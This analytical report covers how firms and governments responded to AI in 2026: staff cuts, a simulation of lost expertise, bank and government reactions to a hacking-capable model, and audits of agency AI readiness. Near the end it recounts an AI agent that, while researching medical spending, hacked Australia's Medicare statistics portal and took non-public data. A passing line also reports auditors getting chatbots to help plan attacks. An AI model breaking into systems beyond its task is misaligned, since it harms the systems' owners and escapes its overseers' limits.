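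The same reasoning applies to contracts with AI suppliers. Challapally and colleagues interviewed a lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a specialized contract-analysis tool. She still drafted with ChatGPT because she found its output better, although the tool's supplier claimed to use the same underlying technology. One lawyer's preference is slight evidence, but it shows how a general product can overtake a specialized one that a firm has already paid for. A short contract would have cost the firm more per month but less overall.

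### The adaptability tax

Layoffs may also be hard to undo because companies train fewer future experts. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that plausible AI output hides the loss of expertise at first. In his account, managers see the work getting done and stop hiring, and years later too few people understand the systems well enough to repair them. His argument is conceptual, and he presents no new data.

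Catrinescu built a simulation based on a similar argument and called the resulting loss the "adaptability tax", meaning the share of a firm's work that goes undone because no experienced worker is available and juniors can't cover it. The simulation starts in November 2022, with juniors doing the half of the firm's work that AI can readily help with and seniors doing the rest. AI suppliers then extend their models to more of the seniors' work each year. The main assumption is that juniors become seniors only by practising, without AI, on work that AI can't yet do. Managers look about three years ahead when they decide how much work to give to AI.

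| Simulated firm | Wage bill in 2035, compared with 2022 | Work undone in 2035 | Work undone in 2050 | Rate of training new seniors in 2035 (2022 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | −21% | 1.5% | 9.1% | 0.36 |
| Firm that fully reuses seniors' corrections to AI output | −21% | 0% | 2.0% | 0.31 |
| Firm that requires AI for at least 90% of work | −18% | 8.4% | 23.0% | 0.10 |
| Firm that gives juniors a fifth of the hard work, without AI | −23% | 4.1% | 4.7% | 0.59 |

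In the main case, the firm gets all its work done until 2032, when it first has too few seniors. For a team that began with ten seniors and about fourteen juniors, the work left undone in 2035 is worth €26,000, while the firm saves €367,000 a year in wages. A manager who looked only at the accounts would therefore keep cutting.

The firm loses its ability to adapt much earlier. Its capacity for work that AI can't do, measured by the number of seniors and the amount of such work, is 41% lower by 2035. In the model, the time needed to train a new senior also rises from about five years in 2022 to nine in 2035, because the average junior's skill falls from 0.73 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. The training time in years is 5 × ln((1 − S) ÷ 0.1), where S is the average junior's skill.

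Catrinescu also simulated a sudden change in 2040, such as a new regulation, after which AI can no longer do a quarter of the firm's work. Twelve years later, the main firm still leaves 16% of its work undone, compared with 5% for the firm that reuses its seniors' corrections. This is the part of the model closest to a capability shift, though the change makes AI less useful instead of more.

All these numbers come from a simulation, and nobody has measured several of its rates. One is the share of difficult work that is specific to the firm, which suppliers can't learn elsewhere. Catrinescu sets it at 40%, but the 2035 loss ranges from zero to 7.6% as the share varies between 10% and 80%. The model also leaves out skills that juniors learn by working with AI. In the model, firms need 17% to 31% fewer seniors by mid-2026, but payroll data show employment of experienced workers flat or rising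 in the same occupations. Catrinescu attributes the difference to growing demand and to firms holding on to staff.

The field evidence covers only parts of the argument. Catrinescu cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish clinics that began using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found a growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. The patients in the two periods may have differed, and the doctors' detection rate might have recovered once they noticed they were missing growths.

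In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, also from 2025, students with unrestricted AI did 17% worse than a control group on a later exam taken without AI. A version that withheld solutions caused no such loss, so the harm depended on how the school used the same model. Neither study followed a company that replaced staff. Payroll records show fewer young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. This fits the assumption that firms are training fewer experts, but it doesn't establish that those firms adapt worse.

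### Which traits go with overreaction

The cases suggest that companies might be more likely to overreact if they have undocumented procedures, judge AI mainly by cost, as Klarna did, or lose experts, as Ford did. In *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*, Ma (2026) adds another possible cause, pressure on managers to show quick profits. He and his colleagues studied hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by American public companies and found that share prices barely moved on average after AI layoffs. Some companies cut staff to raise money for AI before they had invested in it.

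Ma also found no significant link between productivity and the optimism about AI that managers expressed in about 10,000 earnings calls. Employees' views of AI, taken from Glassdoor reviews, were strongly linked with productivity and worsened sharply after AI layoffs. He concludes that the layoffs undermine the gains from AI. But staff at a badly run company may complain about AI along with everything else, so poor management could explain both the reviews and the low productivity.

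Journalists mostly cover companies whose plans went wrong, and the companies whose cuts worked may have been under just as much pressure for quick profits. Angelo reports one of the few comparisons, a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Among those that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% had reduced staff, and the rate was nearly the same whether returns were high or low. So a layoff by itself is weak evidence of whether a company's AI is paying off.

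Reversals are also ambiguous evidence. A union disputed the Commonwealth Bank's call figures and took the case to a tribunal. A bank without a union could have made the same mistake, left customers waiting on the phone and never appeared in any report. Companies known for reversing their decisions may therefore be better than most at discovering their mistakes.

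## A safety-relevant shift: responses to AI hacking skill in 2026

Companies that cut staff too early could usually have tested first and waited for the result. Waiting is more dangerous when a new AI ability helps attackers, because they decide when to strike. In 2026 AI models became so good at hacking that banks, software makers and governments all had to respond to the same danger within months.

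### The announcement in April

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

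Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before other AI developers had similar models. Eleven organizations joined at launch, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the bank JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and promised a public report within 90 days.

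On the same day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met privately with the heads of some of the country's largest banks to make sure they understood the danger (Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026)). Those called in included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs (American Banker, *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*). A White House adviser said the bankers were already in town for other meetings, so the speed of the gathering is weaker evidence of panic than it looks.

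### How the banks responded

Within five weeks, some large American banks were repairing flaws in days that they might previously have left for weeks (Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026)). Mythos had revealed hundreds to thousands of flaws of low to moderate severity and put pressure on the banks to replace ageing software that suppliers would soon stop supporting. Faster repairs might require banks to take systems offline more often. Reuters relied on unnamed people familiar with the work and gave no average repair time, so this is reasonable evidence about a few large banks but weak evidence about the rest.

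Other banks had to respond without the model. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the launch partners, and although several American rivals soon gained access, eurozone banks still had none on 8 May, as S&P Global (2026) reported. ING, the largest bank in the Netherlands, worked with suppliers that had access and reviewed how to repair flaws sooner after discovering them. At the end of May, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said British banks had not yet worked out access either (Kutler and Weldon (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos*).

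Even specialists needed time to learn how to use the model. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told Reuters that his team spent "a solid entire weekend" learning before looking for any flaws. Cohen and Levinthal would expect an organization with less related knowledge to take longer, and a company with no security staff might not learn to use it at all.

### Was the alarm exaggerated?

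Security specialists began to question the alarm within a week. American Banker quoted Alex Stamos, of the start-up Corridor, dismissing Anthropic's dramatic language as a "marketing schtick". Naam, who later compared AI companies' internal figures with the public trend, called the model a "relatively normal" release. The security company Aisle showed small, cheap models the flaws that Anthropic had highlighted and found that the models "recovered much of the same analysis".

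Aisle's result is not very reassuring. Recognizing a flaw that has already been located is presumably easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, so the cheap models may be much weaker than they appear in the comparison. If they are nearly as good, attackers already had the ability that Anthropic was trying to keep from them, and defenders had even less time.

By 20 May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that policymakers feared a crisis while practitioners were calmer. Isaac Evans, head of the software security company Semgrep, accepted that the model was a real technical advance but thought the response had gone further than knowledge of its practical effects could justify. A researcher with early access said that AI had been finding more flaws than people could handle for months, if not years. The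 hard part was checking them, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything.

IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argued the opposite, that governments should treat the model as a national security risk and act urgently. But it also noted that AI models had shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and that another Anthropic model had made a marked jump in February 2026. Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY Mellon, called the development "entirely predictable". If so, organizations that followed the trend had reason to speed up their repairs well before April, and those that started after the announcement may have been late.

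In June, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range three to 13 months). Some sceptics had compared rival models with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, also found a step up in a field that was already improving fast (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

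Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded among 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But some of those organizations had begun spending far more to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. The sceptics were therefore partly right about discovery, but the public evidence supported Anthropic's claims about exploitation.

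### Repairs fall behind

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in a report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had separately searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had repaired 75. Several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

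Companies fixed flaws in their own code faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic scanning product repaired more than 2,100 flaws using a model that was already generally available. Anthropic said this was largely because companies can order their staff to fix their code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in one release while testing Mythos Preview.

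By 2 November Anthropic had recorded 37,966 possible flaws and reported 5,087 of them to 680 open-source projects, which had repaired 629, or about 12% (DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws. Fixes?* (2026)). Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of findings, which omits some of the repairs Anthropic counts in its total. These figures don't show how well the large partners did. Flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products don't appear in the list (KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026)).

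Maintainers also lost time on reports that didn't warrant it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers rated. The model rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A small project that relied on the model's ratings would treat many less serious bugs as urgent.

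Figures on repair times exist for three kinds of organization, but they measure different things.

| Who makes the repair | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of open-source projects | Two weeks on average, spring 2026 | Producing a repair for a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found |
| Some large American banks | Days, where they might have waited weeks, May 2026 | Repairing flaws in the bank's systems |
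| More than 13,000 organizations | Median of 43 days in 2025, up from 32 in 2024 | Fully repairing flaws on a US government list of those that attackers already exploit |

The maintainers' average probably understates how long repairs take, because most of the flaws had been reported only recently and 455 of the 530 were still open. If half of all flaws take 10 days to repair and half take 90, only the 10-day repairs will be finished a month after the flaws are reported, so the average will be 10 days when the true figure is 50.

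The median of 43 days comes from the telecommunications company Verizon's annual study of security breaches, as quoted by CyberScoop. Organizations fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38%. The figures don't separate banks from hospitals or small firms from large ones. They also predate Mythos Preview, as Verizon (2026) notes, so they show how organizations performed before the shift.

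Organizations were already falling behind on repairing security flaws in 2025. According to Verizon figures cited in Security Point Break (2026), they made 63.7 million repairs that year, about 30% more than in 2024, but the number of flaws needing repair rose 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. The share they repaired therefore fell from roughly 17% to 12%.

### The autumn attacks

On 24 November, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI since September, in several sectors (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had paired automated tools, originally built to test an organization's defences, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The FBI had also warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one of these tools.

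The NCSC found that AI let the attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

The autumn attackers mostly used weaknesses that organizations could have fixed long before, whereas most of the alarm in April was about the previously unknown flaws that Anthropic had drawn attention to. DIGIT reported that VulnCheck had counted 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers by early November, and that attackers were known to have exploited only two of them. The danger may have been smaller than Anthropic suggested, or defenders may have repaired the flaws in time.

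A week later the NCSC sounded more worried, warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI had changed the risk for all organizations. Two models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the AI Security Institute had built. The NCSC advised organizations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install patches within hours (KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026)), far sooner than the median of 43 days.

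### Which traits helped

None of these figures come from a study that measured organizations' traits before April and then tracked how the same organizations responded. The case for each trait is based on how repairs work, expert opinion and a few examples.

A software inventory has the clearest reasoning behind it. Sullivan & Cromwell advised that successful patching requires a complete, current list of devices and applications, enough trained staff to test and install the patches, and a way to track their work. Suppose a supplier issues a patch for a program that a hospital runs on 40 machines. A hospital with a good inventory can start installing it that day, while one without an inventory has to find the machines first. If it finds only 35, it may report the job as finished while five remain open to attack. An outsider could check this trait before a shift by picking ten machines at random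 and checking whether they are on the list.

Regularly checking and repairing software also seems to help. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had audited it heavily and run several AI scanners on it before Project Glasswing. When Mythos Preview examined curl in the spring, it found one low-severity flaw. In the autumn Anthropic sent the project 45 more reports. Of the 25 that the maintainers had judged by 9 November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were low-severity flaws. This is a rare case where the trait could be observed before the test, and the results are consistent with it having helped.

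But OpenBSD also had a strong reputation for security, and it still contained a serious flaw for 27 years. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, has credited Anthropic with finding a significant flaw that the project fixed in October. Good routines probably reduce surprises without eliminating them, so an organization also needs to be able to make repairs quickly.

Old systems make quick repair harder. If a supplier no longer supports a program, nobody may be writing repairs for it, and the owner has to replace it or isolate it from the rest of the network. Many banks still run decades-old systems. In American Banker's *'Knock on wood'*, the head of a research firm said big banks had told her they would need a year to prepare the updates. The banks in the Reuters article were repairing some flaws within days. Both accounts could be true, since a bank may fix a single fault quickly and still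 need a year to modernize the system around it. Old systems are a problem outside banking too. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames years of buying "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed.

A bank's size could help or hurt its response. Large banks had the computing power to use Mythos Preview and could afford it, though it cost five times as much as Anthropic's best generally available model. Ryan Hildebrand, chief innovation officer at the much smaller Bankwell Bank, told American Banker that his bank competes "on speed of decision-making". His claim is plausible, but he has an interest in making it and gave no repair times. In the same article, an executive at an engineering company said that hundreds of significant financial institutions couldn't protect themselves against such tools.

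The speed of repairs also depends on who has the authority to decide. Allison Sagraves, a former chief data officer at M&T Bank, told Kutler and Weldon that most institutions have "no clear owner" for how quickly they fix flaws. A repair can interrupt a service customers are using, so the business team that runs the service may disagree with the security team that wants the repair. If nobody has the authority to settle this, the repair waits. Decision authority also mattered in the field experiment on German firms.

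Early access is the hardest factor to judge. Anthropic chose partners whose software many people depend on, so they were mostly large, skilled organizations that would probably have responded well anyway. Access was also less stable than an organizational trait. It grew in June, when Anthropic added about 150 organizations, many of them in power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The same month, the US government cited national security and ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both for all customers. The government lifted the order on 30 June, but defenders who had built their work around either model lost access to it for part of the month.

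Organizations without access to the model could learn about it through contacts with other organizations. Larger American banks told smaller ones what the model had found, according to Reuters, and banks such as ING and UBS learned from suppliers that were testing it. American banks also have a formal group for sharing information about threats, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center. A regulator could easily record membership in advance, but nobody has published figures on whether members repaired their systems faster than non-members.

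Contacts matter partly because organizations depend on software they can't repair themselves. Hildebrand said the industry should focus on the vendors that run banks' core systems, and that conversations with them had barely started. A small bank can therefore have a complete inventory and managers who act quickly, and still have to wait for its supplier to make repairs.

### How far ordinary good practice goes

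The NCSC wrote that good practice could have prevented "nearly everything" it had seen. If so, to be safe in the autumn of 2026, an organization needed to have spent years doing what agencies already recommended, such as installing security fixes, limiting who can log in to what, and removing unused access, but it didn't need to have foreseen the rise of AI hacking. In April, Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers had observed that none of their recommendations was new, and in May Anthropic wrote the same about its own advice.

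A count of victims could make good practice look more protective than it is. Suppose 40 of 1,000 organizations suffer an attack, and 38 of the 40 had poor practice. If half of the 1,000 had poor practice, their risk was 7.6% (38 ÷ 500), compared with 0.4% (2 ÷ 500) for the others. But if 950 had poor practice, the risk was 4% for both groups (38 ÷ 950 and 2 ÷ 50). The NCSC's post does not compare the risks of organizations with good and poor practice.

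The NCSC's judgement is stronger evidence than a count of victims, though, because investigators can often see which weakness the attacker used. If someone came in through a login that the organization should have deleted, deleting it would have stopped that attack. The attacker might then have tried something else, but the NCSC describes searches so exhaustive that each weakness an organization removes should lower its risk. Still, the NCSC knows only about incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so it would be most likely to miss stealthier attacks that use unknown flaws. It also exists partly to promote good practice, which could bias its judgement.

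The standard for good practice also changes. A company that installed all important repairs within 30 days would have beaten the median organization in Verizon's data, yet the NCSC's December advice was to install them within hours. So besides a routine, an organization needs someone who notices when the routine has become too slow and has the authority to change it. Organizations that already track their repair times are in the best position to do this.

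A bank that spent its whole budget on fixing software flaws faster would do little about most breaches. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, making this the most common starting point for the first time in the study's 19 years. The other 69% began in other ways, such as with stolen passwords.

### Was the April reaction proportionate?

The responses to the April announcement took very different amounts of time and money, so they need to be judged separately. The Treasury meeting took some hours from a few busy people. Outsiders could not yet check Anthropic's claims when it was held, and banks were told to prepare but not ordered to buy anything. Even a small chance that the claims were true would have justified the meeting.

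Faster repairs cost more but were also easy to justify. Suppose a bank spends $2 million on bringing repairs forward, which might prevent a $100 million break-in. The expense is worthwhile if the chance of such a break-in is above 2%. The real threshold is lower, because the bank would have had to make most of those repairs eventually. The same threat would not justify replacing the bank's entire core system for $400 million, even if the break-in were certain, because the replacement would cost four times as much as the loss.

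Installing repairs quickly carries a risk that these figures leave out. Tal Kollender, who runs the security company Remedio, told American Banker that repairs sometimes introduce new faults, so a company that installs them without testing may have to undo them. A consultant in the same article advised boards to prepare for the possibility that security budgets might double, with the extra money going to automated repair. The evidence available in April didn't support a permanent increase of that size at every bank, but the events of the autumn have made such an increase easier to defend.

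Anthropic's decision to hold the model back is harder to assess, because nobody knows what would have happened if it had released the model in April. The attacks that followed relied on models and tools that Anthropic didn't control, so holding back its own could not have prevented them. The decision did give some defenders a head start, which Mozilla and the banks used to make repairs. In the open-source projects, however, Anthropic found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that the company withheld the details that would let others check its results. His complaint about the missing details is fair even if the alarm was justified, because organizations deciding how much to spend need evidence from someone other than the seller.

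The cheap, general measures taken in April look proportionate in hindsight, because attacks rose within about five months and faster repair protects against old flaws as well as newly discovered ones. It is still unclear whether the special concern about undiscovered flaws was justified. On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, a period that began only in December 2026, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

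## Audits of public agencies: who can detect and respond

Public agencies have no profits to reveal a poor response to AI, and the harm from their mistakes falls mostly on people who can't go elsewhere. The best evidence about these agencies comes from auditors, who can read contracts, question officials and compare what an agency reports with what it does. This section draws mainly on the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, and Britain's National Audit Office (NAO).

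Agencies also work under rules that slow their responses. They often have to explain a decision to the person it affects. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out that officials can trace an odd database result step by step but may be unable to reproduce an AI system's reasoning. American agencies begin their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year starts. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 32-fold in that time.

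Buying AI can also take a long time. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that awarding a contract under the standard federal rules can take two years. In Britain, the NAO found that government salaries were too low to attract the specialists needed, and that departments had 4,000 digital vacancies by October 2022, The Press and Journal reported. Contractors can stand in for missing staff, but they cost more and leave the government with less expertise of its own.

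### Could the government follow its own AI rules?

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, tested whether American agencies could carry out orders about AI they had already received. They split two presidential orders and one act of Congress, from 2019 and 2020, into 45 requirements. In October and November 2022 they searched public records for evidence that agencies had met each one, giving agencies the benefit of the doubt where the wording was vague.

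The study confirmed that the government had met about 27% of the requirements and missed 16%. It couldn't determine the status of the other 58%. (One table in the paper swaps the 27% and 16%, but the detailed account supports the figures given here.) Work that an agency did but didn't publish would count as unknown, so the study measured openness as well as ability.

Lawrence and colleagues also checked individual agencies and found that five of the 41 that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI had done so. The Department of Energy had written "None" in every section of its plan, while the Department of Health and Human Services had listed 11 relevant laws and four planned regulations. Agencies also had to publish an inventory of their own AI uses, but 76% of 220 agencies had not, including 62% of the 125 agencies with more than 400 employees. Some may have had no AI to report,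 but nearly half of the agencies already known to use machine learning had not published an inventory either.

Compliance was much better by October 2024 than it had been just before ChatGPT, according to *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025). A new presidential order had told agencies to appoint chief AI officers and publish compliance plans, and 30 of 35 large agencies had published one. The comparison with the five that had published plans earlier is imperfect, because the old plans covered how agencies regulated other people's AI and the new ones covered the agencies' own AI. Still, a standard template, a deadline and attention from the White House seem to have helped.

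More prominent agencies also seem more likely to publish a plan. All 24 of the main departments and agencies did, but only 6 of the 11 other large independent agencies published one or declared that they used no AI. Of 42 agencies that filed plans, 88% mentioned an internal AI board, but only 33% mentioned safeguards for generative AI and 21% explained how the safeguards worked. Filing a plan is therefore weak evidence that an agency could handle a capability shift.

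According to GAO, President Trump rescinded the order behind those plans in January 2025. His budget office kept the chief AI officers and the inventories, so auditors can still track both.

### What the inventories count

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the increase from 2024 at 105%, and Brookings put it at 69%. The rates differ because they are based on different 2024 totals. GovExec used 1,757, while the 2,133 quoted in PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives the lower rate.

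Brookings broke the figures down by size.

| Agency size | Agencies reporting, 2025 | Average uses per agency, 2024 | Average uses per agency, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (more than 15,000 employees) | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999) | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000) | 11 | 4 | 5 |

Large agencies are pulling ahead, but a count of AI uses favours them because they have more employees. If a department with 200,000 employees has 211 uses and an office with 500 employees has 5, the office has about ten times as many per employee. Part of the gap also comes from differences in the agencies' missions.

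A long inventory of AI uses isn't necessarily a sign of a good response. Only 1,818 of the uses in the federal inventory were in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). FedScoop reported that agencies had retired roughly 9%, and retiring a tool because it doesn't work is a good response. The inventory also leaves out the Department of Defense, which counted 378 uses in February 2026.

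The entries on risk are more useful for judging readiness. Agencies must flag a use as high-impact if the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people, such as a refusal of benefits. For each high-impact use, they must describe the testing, monitoring and appeals in place. Brookings found that more than 85% of the entries for high-impact uses in operation lacked some of this information. Officials may have run tests without recording them, but without the old results they can't tell whether a newer model does the job better or worse.

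Agencies leave some AI uses off their lists. GAO (2026), in *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management*, found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had left out several AI tools for building criminal cases. It also found that 62 entries had at least one fault and that more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit. Collins (2026), in *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases*, reports that the Small Business Administration didn't consistently publish its uses either.

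### Expertise that can leave within a year

An agency can quickly lose AI expertise that looks lasting, as the IRS did. The IRS reported 10 AI uses in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025, of which 61% were still in development. In 2025 the government cut the agency's staff heavily, and the agency's research and analytics group lost 63 people who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. A hiring freeze kept the IRS from using its fast-track power to recruit data scientists. The team that oversees AI stopped checking the quality of inventory entries because it no longer had enough staff. Officials still planned to use more AI but had not worked out which skills they needed.

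The cuts may also damage the IRS's AI models. With fewer enforcement staff, the agency will audit fewer taxpayers, so it will have fewer audit results for training the models. It may also struggle to retrain them when tax law changes.

An outside rating of the agency's in-house knowledge in 2024 would have overstated its ability a year later. Firms lose experts too, as Ford did, but a change of government can remove them from many agencies at once. Brookings found that the share of federal technical job advertisements asking for AI skills rose from zero in 2016 to about 8% in 2024. Many of the most recent hires were still on probation when the 2025 cuts began, which made them easier to dismiss, but nobody has published how many left. Leaders can still act fast in such conditions, as the Treasury secretary did when he met the bank chiefs in April 2026, but the IRS, which is part of the Treasury,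 would need staff to act on any warning of its own.

At the same time, decisions moved up to more senior officials. The Treasury began to require the secretary's approval for every new contract, and the IRS could renew the licences behind several of its AI projects for only six months at a time. Staff had to justify the same licences at every renewal, although short contracts normally make it easier to change course. The IRS also lost one of its translation tools when the contract was cancelled without consulting the officials who ran it.

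Buying AI takes expertise as well. GAO studied 13 AI purchases at four agencies, read 44 contracts and agreements, and interviewed officials at those four and the Department of Commerce. All five agencies reported a shortage of experts such as data scientists. Staff on one VA project said they had struggled to write criteria for comparing suppliers, as the theory of absorptive capacity would predict. Federal Emergency Management Agency officials couldn't share an AI system's damage assessments with other federal and state bodies because they had not secured the data rights when they signed.

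GAO kept only problems that most of the agencies had raised and then confirmed them with the rest, so the agreement among all five partly results from this method. But GAO chose two of the agencies because they were relatively experienced at buying AI. If those two are short of experts, less experienced agencies probably are too.

Among agencies' AI uses whose origin is known, Brookings found contractors involved in about half of those not yet in operation and 72% of those in operation. This may be because newer projects rely more on in-house staff, or because agencies can build a prototype but not a finished system. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) also found that even high-security agencies depend heavily on commercial suppliers.

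### Posts without staff

Appointing somebody to lead on AI may be a weak predictor of a good response. Wang, Suzgun and colleagues identified 80 chief AI officers. Of these, 89% already held another senior job, such as running the agency's computer systems, and only one came from outside government. About two thirds of agencies requested no specific AI funding in their 2025 budgets, though uncertainty about the budget may have discouraged them. The rest requested an average of $270,000 for the officer's work, excluding the Department of Defense, which requested $435 million.

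Even a well-funded office can lack the staff for oversight. The Pentagon's chief AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department moved it under the official in charge of research and engineering, according to GAO's *Actions and Opportunities to Implement Responsible Use in DOD* (2026). In January 2026 a new strategy called for faster adoption. A month later, the office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Counting authorized posts would have overstated the office's staffing.

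Support from an immediate superior may matter more than a title. Several federal technologists who had turned a trial into a working system told Brookings that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. But they were explaining their own success, and others with equally supportive supervisors may have failed. Similarly, the audits document shortages of experts at particular agencies but don't compare how well agencies with more and fewer experts responded to the same change.

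British evidence has the same limits and is older. The National Audit Office (NAO) report *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) found that 37% of the public bodies that answered a survey had put AI into use, with 74 uses between them, and that 70% were running or planning trials. Obstacles included ageing computer systems, poor data and missing skills. The NAO has since moved towards advice with its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), written for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies. The guide could help them ask for test results before approving a wider roll-out.

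### Testing institutes as shared expertise

Most agencies can't employ people to test the latest models, but a government can employ one team to do it for all of them, as Britain does with its AI Security Institute. In December, just after two models had solved the institute's hardest hacking test, the National Cyber Security Centre, which has a wide audience, called for much faster repairs. It is too early to know how many agencies have followed this advice.

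The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. GAO mostly describes what the center plans to do, which is to evaluate the security of AI systems with other agencies and companies and to develop test methods that others can use. Other public bodies have also begun testing. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reports that GAO's own investigators got four public chatbots to help them develop detailed plans for attacks.

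Central testing saves specialist time. If a proper evaluation takes three specialists a month, 41 agencies testing separately would need 123 months of specialist work for each new model, while a single institute would need three. But the institute can't tell a grants office whether a model judges its applications correctly, so the office still has to test the model on its own past cases. A central team is best suited to testing for dangers that all agencies share, such as models becoming better at hacking.

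An institute also has to know that a model exists and what it is doing. The AI system that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 was one OpenAI was using internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body, then hacked into Medicare's statistics website and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts these events in order, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

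| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. | 83 |
| 11 September | Security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials now know | 92 |

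OpenAI told Services Australia that its agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). But three other government systems might have been affected, and Albanese complained to OpenAI's Sam Altman about the slow disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

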